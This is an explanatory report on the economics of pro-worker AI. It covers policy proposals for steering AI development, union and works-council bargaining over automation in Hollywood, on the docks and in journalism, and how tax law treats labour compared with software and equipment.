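The closest real counterpart to the Assistant is a tool that Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers. Engineers used to read a factory's sensor data and requests for help, write a report recommending repairs, and translate it into the client's language. A language model trained on such documents now drafts and translates the report, and an engineer corrects it. Technicians can also send the tool pictures of faulty equipment and get step-by-step suggestions. The tool is said to halve the time each report takes. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to increase demand for engineers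 and electricians, but they have no wage data. Engineers who finish reports in half the time will stay as busy as before only if clients order twice as many reports or the engineers find other useful work.

The evidence is better for a simpler tool on a Chinese delivery platform. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, so those with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts text to speech and speech to text during calls. The gap in reviews closed, and the couriers with impaired hearing then outperformed the others, which is consistent with their greater experience.

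How an employer uses a tool can matter more than how the tool works. At a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities, an AI assistant called Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their work orders and checks the results by camera. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two technologies differ little, but they consider only the first potentially pro-worker because its purpose is to support workers' independence. They cannot predict which use employers will prefer. A subsidy for this kind of software could therefore fund either use.

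### Why firms might build too few of these tools

A tool that makes workers more productive should also benefit their employer, so it is not obvious why firms would neglect it. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that firms do neglect pro-worker AI, but they base this on anecdotes and admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how AI investment is divided between kinds of tool. They concede that pro-worker tools may be harder to build or less profitable, though they find three other explanations more convincing.

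Managers may accept some loss of output to make staff easier to replace, for the same reason that firms automate jobs that pay rents. The incentive is stronger where they hope to weaken a union. AI developers may keep making automation software because the leading companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. Many AI researchers also see a machine that surpasses people at everything as the field's highest goal. If they expect to reach it soon, they have little reason to build tools that need a skilled user.

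The explanation based on managers' incentives is the strongest, because it identifies who gains from a wasteful decision and some evidence supports it. Developers' path dependence is a market failure only if another path would have been better, which nobody can observe. If the researchers' goal leads a company to wrongly neglect electricians, it should lose business to a rival that sells them a useful assistant, unless a few large firms make it too hard for rivals to get started.

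### Public purchasing in health care and education

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine directions for policy:

1. Use public spending to encourage pro-worker AI in health care and education.
2. Hire more AI experts in government.
3. Fund research on how people and AI can work together.
4. Run competitions for the best tools.
5. Tax labour and equipment more equally.
6. Enforce competition law.
7. Give workers a voice in how employers use AI.
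8. Protect workers and creators whose expertise is used to train AI.
9. Loosen occupational licensing, so that people with better tools may do more kinds of work.

The first proposal involves the most money. Health care accounts for about 18 percent of American GDP and education for about 6 percent. Government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues want agencies to set goals, buy tools that meet them, and consider paying through Medicare and Medicaid for AI-assisted care from nurse practitioners. They do not want the government to write the software or dictate how staff use it.

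Contracts can change what developers build. Suppose one program lets a school teach the same lessons with 10% fewer teachers, while another shows teachers which pupils are stuck and suggests how to regroup the class. A school district that rewards savings will buy the first, but one that pays for pupils' progress may prefer the second. If enough districts choose the second, developers will have a reason to build more tools like it. Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop such a tool, with a first trial planned in India, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

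Paying for results also reduces the need for officials to predict which approach will succeed. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend prize competitions like those run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, though they doubt that the many publicly funded failures such a system produces would be politically acceptable in the United States.

Public purchasing has limits even where it works. Paying for nurse practitioners' AI-assisted care would help nurses and probably patients, but it would expose doctors to more competition, so it is not clearly pro-worker by the five-part test. If a government refused to buy any tool that saved labour, taxpayers and patients would pay more for two services that are already expensive. Public purchasing would also do little for Carla, because a private insurer chooses its own software.

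### When steering is better than redistribution

Steering may be worthwhile even without a market failure, if compensating people afterwards is expensive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, have developed this argument in several versions of one paper. Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), in *Steering Technological Progress*, imagine a planner who wants to maximise

W = Σ θᵢ · uᵢ(cᵢ)

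where cᵢ is what person *i* consumes, uᵢ is the benefit they get from it, and θᵢ is their weight, as in Kasy's formula.

If the planner can transfer money between people at no cost, she should choose whatever technology produces the most and then share out the proceeds. Competitive firms would choose the same technology, so steering would only waste output. If she cannot transfer any money, technology is her only way to change incomes. She should then keep adjusting it until

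Σ θᵢ · uᵢ′(cᵢ) · Δcᵢ = 0

Here uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the value to person *i* of an extra dollar, and Δcᵢ is the change in their income from one more small adjustment. At that point any further gain to workers is worth no more than the loss to owners. The planner therefore favours labour-using innovation, which raises wages, and accepts some loss of output to get it.

In one of their examples, either capital or labour can do each task, and the share of tasks that firms automate equals the share of income that goes to capital owners. If capital and labour are equally plentiful, the market automates half the tasks. A planner who counts everyone equally but cannot transfer money between people would automate only about 35 percent, assuming that workers are four-fifths of the population and that a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

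| | Market alone | Steering, no transfers | Market plus a free transfer of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Workers' income | 50 | 62 | 65 |
| Owners' income | 50 | 33 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Both groups do better with the free transfer than with steering. Steering takes 17 from owners and delivers 12 to workers, a loss of about 28 percent. If taxes and benefits lost a larger share than that, steering would be the cheaper way to give workers the same gain.

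A little steering reduces output far less. Cutting automation from 50 to 49 percent of tasks moves about 1 from owners to workers and lowers total output by only 0.02. The loss is small because the market has already automated tasks until one more adds almost nothing to output. So if even a few percent of transfers is lost, the best policy combines transfers with some steering. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find in the current version of *Steering Technological Progress* that steering brings greater benefits when the safety net is less efficient.

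Jackson and Kanik take the opposite extreme, assuming that people work the same amount however heavily the state taxes them, so taxes and subsidies on wages waste nothing. Transfers from workers whom AI complements to those it competes with can then leave every group better off without any steering of the technology. Real tax systems fall somewhere in between. Besides administrative losses, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022), in slides for *Steering Technological Progress*, count political resistance to large transfers as an obstacle, which was the main problem for Americans who lost out to Chinese imports. Steering needs support from the same political system, though its cost is less visible than a tax.

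As AI improves, the case for steering at first gets stronger, because workers become poorer and each extra dollar matters more to them. Korinek and Stiglitz find that past a certain point the benefits decline and policy should shift towards redistribution. If wages make up 50 of a total income of 100, raising them by 10 percent gives workers 5. If wages make up 5 of 1,000, the same increase gives workers 0.5, while a 1 percent tax on all other income would bring in almost 10. Any remaining steering should then aim at people's well-being more than their productivity. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, a plain-language account of the research, presents steering as a means of giving governments time to set up other ways to share income.

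### Would schooling pass the test?

Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Under it, a tool must expand workers' capabilities and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable largely because it is scarce. People who could read and write did well when few others could. Universal schooling made those skills common, so under the five-part test it counts as an expertise-levelling technology with mixed effects on workers. Gans doubts that anyone, including Acemoglu and his co-authors, sees schooling that way.

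The taxi trade is an example of this tension. Navigation and ride-hailing apps let almost anyone with a car do work that once required detailed knowledge of a city. Many more people became drivers, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67 percent of the American average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018, by Acemoglu and colleagues' calculation. In their slides, Korinek and Stiglitz use Google Maps as an example of progress that helps workers, because it has enabled millions of people to earn money by driving, but it may not have helped established taxi drivers.

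Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this by writing that technologies which fail their test are "not necessarily socially undesirable", so calling schooling's effects mixed is no argument against schools. Expertise can also become more common and stay well paid if demand grows fast enough. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Allowing for demand removes the contradiction but makes the definition harder to use, because a tool's effect on pay then depends on future demand. Gans makes this point about the proposed teaching tool, which might make teachers more valuable or let more people teach well enough to compete with them. An agency would do better to measure what happens to pay, staffing and pupils' results than to certify a tool as pro-worker before buying it.

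Gans also wants advocates of steering to identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. He calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no clear connection to a bias in AI development, which is too harsh on some of them. Korinek and Stiglitz show in their 2020 draft how such a bias can arise. Workers with specialised skills make production more efficient but can bargain for higher pay, so firms choose a less productive process that makes workers easier to replace. Giving workers a say in that choice addresses the problem, and competition policy could help start-ups that want to build something different. Gans's complaint applies to looser licensing, which may be a good idea but corrects none of the three failures that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. Korinek and Stiglitz's main argument rests on the cost of redistribution, so it does not require a market failure.

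James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank, adds in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) that new jobs often come from unexpected places. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis. GPS made delivery apps and ride-hailing possible. Railways displaced canal boatmen but created a need for managers in large companies and national shipping networks. He argues that designing technology around today's jobs could prevent new ones from appearing.

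These examples are a good reason not to ban or penalise a tool based on a jobs forecast. They are less reassuring about the people a tool displaces, since a canal boatman did not necessarily become a railway manager. The number of bank tellers eventually fell, once customers could bank by phone. Pethokoukis expects higher productivity to bring higher wages "eventually", and the experience of the handloom weavers shows how long that can take. His argument is also weaker against public purchasing, because when a school district buys a teaching tool, everyone else can still develop something different.

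### Is AI too unreliable to work alone?

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective at helping most experts than at replacing them, largely because it makes mistakes. They argue that a tool has to be almost flawless to work alone, since nobody would accept a spreadsheet that produced made-up numbers, but that an imperfect tool can still be useful for advising an expert, as a stethoscope is for a doctor.

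AI was still far from flawless in late 2026. METR's 27-hour horizon is the task length at which AI fails half the time, and no model passed Epoch AI's test of office work. The claim about reliability therefore still holds for long and open-ended work.

The conclusion that unreliable AI will not replace many people is weaker, because a firm can keep a few experts to check its output. Suppose an engineer needs 10 hours to write a report, and a model gets nine in ten right. If checking a report takes an hour, checking them all and rewriting the bad ones takes an average of 2 hours per report, so one engineer can do the work of five. If checking takes 8 hours, the average is 9 hours and the firm saves little. The number of people AI displaces therefore depends on how much work checking takes as well as on the error rate. Programmers can test much of their code automatically, but a doctor may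 have to examine the patient again to check a diagnosis. The argument for collaboration has weakened most in software and other work that is easy to check.

The remaining experts may do better work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and has more time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy. But if each case takes a tenth of the time, law firms will need fewer lawyers unless clients bring ten times as many cases or pay for much more work on each.

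Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that can outperform people at everything is far off, but they cannot rule it out, and they want governments to prepare for several possible futures. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider a future in which machines make human expertise economically worthless. The main task would then be to keep democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. Because AI is improving so fast, a programme that helps nurses or electricians within a year or two is a safer investment than one that takes ten years to produce a new profession.

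### What happened when governments steered technology

Governments can change which technologies people use. A 2009 law offered American hospitals money for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that did not, and the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. Another programme has subsidised internet access for schools and libraries since the 1990s, and by 2021, 95 percent of American public-school classrooms had Wi-Fi. Acemoglu and colleagues cite both as precedents, but these figures measure only adoption, not whether doctors or teachers benefited.

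Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American physicians at work for *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016) and found that they spent 27 percent of their office day with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work. Doctors had paperwork before 2009 too, so the study does not show that the 2009 law made things worse. But hospitals could earn the law's payments without saving their doctors any time, and a programme for AI in hospitals could repeat that mistake.

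The United States has also tried withholding money from automation. In 1979 the agriculture secretary, Bob Bergland, said the federal government should not fund research into machines that replace farm workers, and support for such research shrank. But growers could still hire plenty of immigrant workers, and field work remained among the country's worst-paid jobs.

California succeeded with a narrower aim when it banned the short-handled hoe in 1975. The hoe forced farm workers to stoop all day and injured their backs, and after the ban growers switched to long-handled ones. Noah Smith looked in *Power and Progress* for a case in which a government made employers use a different technology for their workers' benefit and found none, but the hoe ban comes close. It was unusually easy because the injuries were obvious and the better tool already existed.

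## Collective bargaining over AI at work

California's farm workers needed a state ban to get rid of the short-handled hoe. Workers with a union can negotiate over their tools directly, and they have reason to start before any machine arrives, because an employer that could automate a job has more bargaining power over wages even if it never does so.

### How the threat of automation lowers pay

Economists often analyse wage talks with a bargaining model by the mathematician John Nash. The two sides split the surplus, meaning whatever they make together beyond what each could get without the other. The wage is then

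w = b + β(y − b − d)

where y is what the worker produces, b is what she could earn elsewhere, d is the profit the employer could make without her, and β is her share of the surplus.

Suppose a clerk produces 120 a year, could earn 60 elsewhere and gets 40 percent of the surplus. At first the employer would make nothing without her, so the surplus is 60 and her pay is 84. Then a vendor offers an AI system that would do her job for 80. The employer could now make 40 without her, which shrinks the surplus to 20 and her pay to 68. The clerk keeps her job and the employer doesn't buy the system, but 16 a year moves from wages to profit.

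Another theory of bargaining, in which an alternative matters only if it is better than the deal on offer, predicts a smaller drop. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, found this theory closer to how people behaved. At a wage of 84 the employer keeps 36, and the AI system would leave it 40, so the clerk would have to accept 80 but no less. A system costing 90 would not affect her pay, whereas Nash's formula would cut it to 72.

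There is some evidence that the threat of automation lowers wages even when employers do not automate. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found this effect using American survey data and an index of how easily each job could be automated. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. Union members may have had more surplus to lose, but the result suggests that membership alone does not protect workers from the threat. Leduc and Liu (2024) argue that the threat also keeps pay from rising much in good times, when employers would otherwise have to offer more. Workers do get some benefit, because the option to automate makes advertising a job more attractive to employers, as Leduc and Liu note in *Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of the work.

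Lower pay also gives an employer less reason to replace a worker. At a wage of 84, the employer would save 4 by buying the system, and at 68 it would lose 12. This protects some jobs, but probably not enough. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores the spending that its layoffs take away from other firms. In that model, falling wages weaken the incentive to automate, but firms still automate too much.

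### What a contract, a strike or a law can change

Each of these works on a different part of the calculation. The table applies Nash's formula to the same clerk.

| Situation | What changes | Clerk's pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | | 84 |
| AI available for 80 | Employer could make 40 without her | 68 |
| Contract forbids replacing her | Employer's alternative disappears | 84 |
| Contract charges 20 for each automated job | AI costs 100 | 76 |
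| Law requires consultation, which costs the employer 5 per job | AI costs 85 | 70 |
| Ten clerks threaten to strike; AI can cover four of them | Employer would lose the other six clerks' output | 77.60 |

In the last row, the ten clerks produce 1,200 together and could earn 600 elsewhere. With AI covering four jobs, the employer would make 160 without them, so the surplus is 440 and the clerks' share brings their total pay to 776. If AI could cover all ten jobs, each clerk's pay would be back at 68 and the threat to strike would add nothing to it. *Unions and robots* argues more generally that machines make strikes cheaper for employers, which reduces the benefit of joining a union.

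Consultation has little effect in this model because the employer can still go ahead with its plan when the talks end. It may matter more in a real workplace if staff learn of the plan early enough to look for other work, or if they can tell the manager something that changes the manager's mind.

A ban on replacing workers with AI costs society nothing as long as the AI system uses resources worth 80 a year to free a worker who would produce 60 elsewhere. But if the system's cost drops to 30 during the contract, each protected job wastes 30 a year. Since AI is improving quickly, a long ban is riskier than a charge or a short contract that both sides can renegotiate.

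### The Hollywood contracts

American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), had demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Before the strike the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

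The contract that ended the strike mostly removes the savings from AI instead of banning it. Under the WGA (2023) agreement with the studios, AI is not a writer. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite must disclose where it came from and pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material, instead of the lower rewrite fee. The AI draft can't reduce the writer's credit. Studios may not require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts, and writers need the studio's consent to use one. The union sought a ban on AI training but did not win it, and both sides reserved their legal rights.

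The successor contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps these terms. It also requires a studio to notify the union if it sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on members' scripts. If the union asks, the studio must then meet with it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). The union can therefore ask for payment, but the contract does not guarantee any.

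Stronger AI terms would have competed with health cover for the union's limited bargaining power. The WGA's summary of the deal (2026) describes a health fund strained by rising costs and fewer jobs in a shrinking industry. The studios agreed to an estimated $280 million in new contributions to the fund, while most minimum rates rose by only 1.5 percent in the first year, well below inflation.

Actors face two substitutes. A digital replica copies a real performer, while a synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure who resembles nobody real. The actors' union's 2023 contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2023) requires consent and payment for most new uses of replicas. If a studio puts a background actor's replica in a principal role, it owes the minimum rate for the days the actor would have worked. Studios also may not use replicas to avoid hiring the number of background actors the contract covers, which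 one of its schedules sets at 25 a day for a television production and 85 for a film. They can still add digital crowds beyond those numbers. The protection against synthetic performers is much weaker, since studios only have to give notice and bargain over payment, "if any".

In the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek a fee equal to an actor's pay each time a studio used a synthetic performer. The proposal was known as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. The studios refused. Under the compromise described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studios may put a synthetic performer in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract does not define that phrase. A studio must notify the union and negotiate, and the union expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month.

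An arbitrator can also award more than the actor would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). This uncertainty deters studios, because one that expects to save 40 by using a synthetic performer gains nothing on average if it has an even chance of paying 80 in damages. The same contract bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike wherever the actor could have refused to work. This preserves the threat of a strike, which would be weak if studios could finish the film with replicas.

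### Dockworkers and journalists

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts won tighter limits on automation after a three-day strike in October 2024. Their contract covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and runs until September 2030. The *Master Contract* between the union and USMX, the employers' alliance, bars employers from developing fully automated terminals, using container equipment "devoid of human interaction", or operating ship-to-shore cranes by remote control.

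Employers may introduce partial automation, but only after a long process. An employer must notify the union in writing before buying the equipment, and the local parties then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The whole process can take about seven months, plus the hearing. The union can delay such a system and shape the jobs around it, but it has no permanent veto. Employers may also use remotely operated yard cranes, with at least one operator per crane when ships and trucks are being served at the same time.

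Enforcement is unusually strong. The union can demand an independent audit of any new technology. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers, and the union may withhold labour if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation. Employers have paid into that fund since 1960 through a charge on containers that union members did not pack or unpack. Later contracts added more charges, and the money helps pay for extra wages and health care. Containers eliminated much of the dockworkers' old work, and the charges give those who remain a share of the savings.

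The union kept its earlier contracts' ban on full automation and added guaranteed jobs where employers install partly automated equipment, as Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains. On the West Coast, where terminals such as Long Beach already run driverless trucks and cranes, the dockworkers' union had less success in 2023 when it tried to make up for earlier concessions, S&P Global reported.

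Unionized journalists at Politico have tested whether AI clauses can be enforced. Their contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that substantially changed their work, and to have humans oversee AI used to gather news. Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. In November 2025, more than a year after the first summaries appeared, an arbitrator found that the company had broken the contract in both cases.

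### Works councils, company boards and sector agreements

In all these cases a union had to win a say through negotiation, whereas several European countries give workers one by law. German employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which must agree before the employer introduces technology capable of monitoring their behaviour or performance. Since 2021 the employer has also had to tell the council about planned uses of AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess them. The council cannot call a strike, but if a larger company fundamentally changes how people work, the council can obtain a plan to compensate those who lose out, through a conciliation board if necessary.

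These rights have gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a works council block ChatGPT at a company where staff used it voluntarily through private accounts, because the employer could not see the data and so could not monitor anyone. Most small workplaces also have no works council.

German workers also elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000, though shareholders keep the casting vote. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a reform that abolished worker seats for smaller stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept them for older ones. Companies with worker directors invested more and outsourced less than those founded just after the cut-off, and they didn't pay more for comparable workers. Economists had long feared that worker directors would deter investment,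 since owners might expect workers to claim the returns. Board seats instead seem to have made owners and staff more willing to invest together, without giving staff a larger share of the proceeds.

Worker representation appears to have little effect on pay in Finland and Norway. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees representation in companies with at least 150 staff, and found slightly higher productivity and little effect on wages. In Norway, employees earn more at companies with worker directors, but *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference to those companies being larger and more unionised.

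Wages in the Nordic countries depend heavily on agreements between unions and employers' associations, which cover from roughly 70 percent of employees in Norway to nearly 90 percent in Sweden and Finland. Many of these agreements set terms for a whole sector. The Norwegian union and employers' confederations signed a national agreement on computer systems as early as 1975. It gave workers the right to information about new systems and let them elect a representative to deal with those systems. Sweden requires employers to negotiate with unions before making important changes, but employers make the final decision.

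European Union law adds duties to inform and consult, including on the software that platforms such as delivery apps use to manage their workers. The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell staff and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. American law is narrower. An employer must bargain with an existing union over pay, conditions and the effects of job cuts, but has no such duty to staff without a union. California's legislature passed a bill requiring employers to give notice before using automated systems for decisions such as discipline or dismissal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

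### Insiders, investment and non-union rivals

Critics argue that bargaining protects people who already have jobs at the expense of everyone else. The dockworkers' contract gives some support to this, as its top hourly rate rises from $39 to $63 over six years, while newcomers started at $27 and need four years to reach the top. Strong worker representation may also help explain why robots in German factories mainly reduced job openings for young people, since unions answer to their members, who don't include graduates whom firms never hire.

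Unions might also slow useful technology, though the evidence is divided. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) compared American companies where unions narrowly won elections with those where they narrowly lost. Three years later, the companies with new unions produced 8.7 percent fewer patents, and the patents were less influential. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found less digital equipment in German workplaces with a works council, except in those with a lot of physically demanding work, where councils encouraged it. *Robots and Worker Voice* found that, among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. The two European studies show correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of close elections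 or the German board reform.

These findings may differ because the two countries set pay at different levels. American unions bargain company by company, so owners may invest less if they expect the union to claim part of the gains. German unions negotiate much of pay at sector level, which leaves works councils and worker directors to deal with how a company uses its machines.

Customers worry about higher prices more than the evidence on ports warrants. If all 24,000 dockworkers worked 2,000 hours a year at the top rate, the full raise would cost about $1.15 billion a year before overtime. Their ports handle more than 25 million standard container units a year, so the raise would add less than $50 per unit. Forgone automation could cost more, but automated terminals have often disappointed. In *The future of automated ports* (2018), the consultancy McKinsey found that automated ports cut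 operating costs by 15 to 35 percent, while productivity fell by 7 to 15 percent. Better AI could improve those results before the contract expires in 2030.

The threat from non-union competitors is more serious. *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure* (Wang and Young, 2022) studied American union elections from 1981 to 2005 and found that a union win reduced a workplace's employment and chance of survival, especially in manufacturing. Companies with several sites could move production to another site. An earlier study of close elections, *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers* (DiNardo and Lee, 2004), found little effect on survival, but also almost no effect on wages. Software work is even easier to move than factory work, and a start-up making films with synthetic actors need not sign the Hollywood contracts. Sector agreements reduce this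 problem at home because rival employers face the same terms, but these agreements can't stop work from moving abroad.

### Whom bargaining reaches

In the United States, workers with the strongest contracts seldom have the jobs most exposed to AI. The table shows the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 figures alongside a rough grouping of sectors by exposure.

| American sector | Union members | Exposure to current AI |
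|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 1–2% | High |
| Professional and technical services | 1–2% | High |
| Construction | About 10% | Low |
| Transport and warehousing | About 15% | Mostly low |
| Local government | About 38% | High for clerks, lower for police and firefighters |
| All private employers | 5.9% | Varies |
| All public employers | 32.2% | Varies |

Carla, the insurance clerk, almost certainly has no union. Public employees such as teachers and city clerks often do, so American bargaining over AI may matter most in government offices in the next few years. Private office workers would gain the same protection only if they organised workplaces where unions have hardly any members, or if Congress made it easier to bargain for whole sectors. A Swedish insurance clerk probably already works under a collective agreement, and her union can raise AI when it next negotiates.

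## Taxes on AI and automation

Tax law already affects whether a firm hires a person or buys a machine. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the United States taxes labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. Their estimated rate for equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. About half of that decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of machines sooner.

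### How big is the gap?

Economists measure the tax on a machine with a marginal effective tax rate, which is the share of a new investment's return that goes to tax over the investment's life. The timing of deductions can matter as much as the official tax rate. Suppose a company pays 21 percent tax and spends 100 on software that brings in 110 a year later. If it deducts the 100 when the income arrives, it pays tax on a profit of 10, which takes 21 percent of the return. If it deducts the 100 on the day of purchase, it saves 21 in tax and needs only 79 of its own money. A year later it pays 23.1 in tax and keeps 86.9. That is a 10 percent return on its 79, the same as it would have earned with no tax.

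Shareholders' personal taxes raise the marginal effective tax rate on an investment, and the deduction for interest lowers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the current rate on software at 7.8 percent if shareholders finance it and minus 23.3 percent, a subsidy, if lenders do. With a typical mix of the two, the rate is 1.8 percent.

Congress allowed firms to deduct the full cost of equipment and software immediately from 2018 to 2022, then reduced the share in steps to 40 percent. The 2025 tax act permanently restored the full deduction. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the act lowered the corporate rate on equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and on off-the-shelf software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. These figures come from a different model, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier series, but they suggest that the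 gap with labour is at least as wide as it was after 2017. The act probably increases firms' investment only slightly, with a central estimate of 1.4 percent.

The gap can change a decision when the choice is close. Suppose a clerk would accept a job paying 36,000 a year after tax. Software that could do the same work costs 40,000 a year in electricity, support and wear, and its investors want another 5,000 after tax.

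| | Clerk | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without tax | 36,000 | 45,000 |
| Employer's cost with 25.5% tax on labour and 5% on capital | 48,300 | 45,300 |
| Employer's cost with 18.2% tax on labour and 26.7% on capital | 44,000 | 46,800 |

At the rates in the middle row, the employer buys the software, even though it uses up 9,000 more than the clerk would need to be paid. At the rates in the bottom row, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider best for the economy, the employer hires the clerk. About three-quarters of the change comes from the lower tax on labour. Raising the capital tax alone would leave the software cheaper than the clerk, because that tax falls only on the investors' 5,000.

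Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, denies that the tax system favours machines. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), he argues that letting firms deduct the cost of machines immediately is equal treatment, because they have always deducted wages that way. He adds that the top federal rates are about the same, at 40.8 percent on wages and roughly 40 percent on corporate profits, including shareholders' taxes. His figures can be right even if some machines are taxed lightly, because immediate deduction exempts an ordinary return and taxes only what exceeds it. A hugely profitable AI system can therefore be taxed at a high average rate, while a machine that barely pays for itself, such as one slightly cheaper than the clerk it would replace, is taxed at almost zero.

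Michel's argument about payroll taxes is harder to answer. The example assumes that the clerk would turn down a job that paid her less than 36,000 after tax. If she would accept less, the tax would lower her pay instead of making her more expensive to employ. *The Incidence of Payroll Taxation* (1997), by Jonathan Gruber, found this in Chile, where wages rose by about as much as payroll taxes fell and employment did not change. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019), by Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim, found the opposite when Sweden cut payroll taxes for young workers. Their take-home wages did not rise relative to those of slightly older workers, but their employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. The Swedish result may be more relevant to AI, since the clearest sign of harm so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people.

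### When a tax on machines makes sense

A general economic argument against taxing what firms use in production is that the tax can push them into costlier methods. Suppose a furniture maker can build a table with 100 worth of labour or 90 worth of robot time. A 20 percent tax on robots raises the cost of robot time to 108, so the firm uses labour. The government collects nothing, and the table takes 10 more in resources than necessary. A tax on finished tables would have raised money without changing how the firm makes them. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971), by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, proved that a government should avoid taxes that distort how firms produce, even if it cares about inequality, provided it can set a suitable tax on every product and every kind of labour.

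No government can do all that, and the case for taxing machines depends on what is missing. Acemoglu and colleagues accept the Diamond–Mirrlees result if taxes on labour and capital are already right. They argue that American taxes are not. In their model, people work until an extra hour costs them, in time and effort,

wage × (1 − f) × (1 − t)

where t is the tax on labour and f is the gap that bargaining or other frictions open between pay and what it takes to attract a worker. If f is 15 percent and t is 25.5 percent, an hour that produces 100 costs the worker only 63, so society loses 37 whenever she goes without that hour of work. A machine that saves the firm almost nothing is then a bad trade. Stopping it costs little output and puts someone back to work.

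Their remedy is an automation tax that applies only to machines used for tasks at which people have the advantage. A faster computer for a designer would be exempt, while a self-checkout might not be. The table shows their estimates of the effects of three reforms to the tax system of the 2010s.

| Reform | Employment | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Tax labour at 18.2% and capital at 26.7% | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
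| Keep existing taxes and add a 10.15% automation tax | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Add a 12.9% automation tax and cut the capital tax from 10% to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

The last reform taxes some machines but lowers the tax on machines in general, which helps workers by making the equipment they use cheaper. The gains are smaller than the employment figures suggest, because people who work more give up time they also value. Even the first reform is worth only 0.38 percent of consumption. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout can do something productive elsewhere. That is true of many cashiers, and the tax helps only to the extent that the others end up with less work. A tax office would also have to decide which machines to tax, although the same AI model can replace one worker and assist another.

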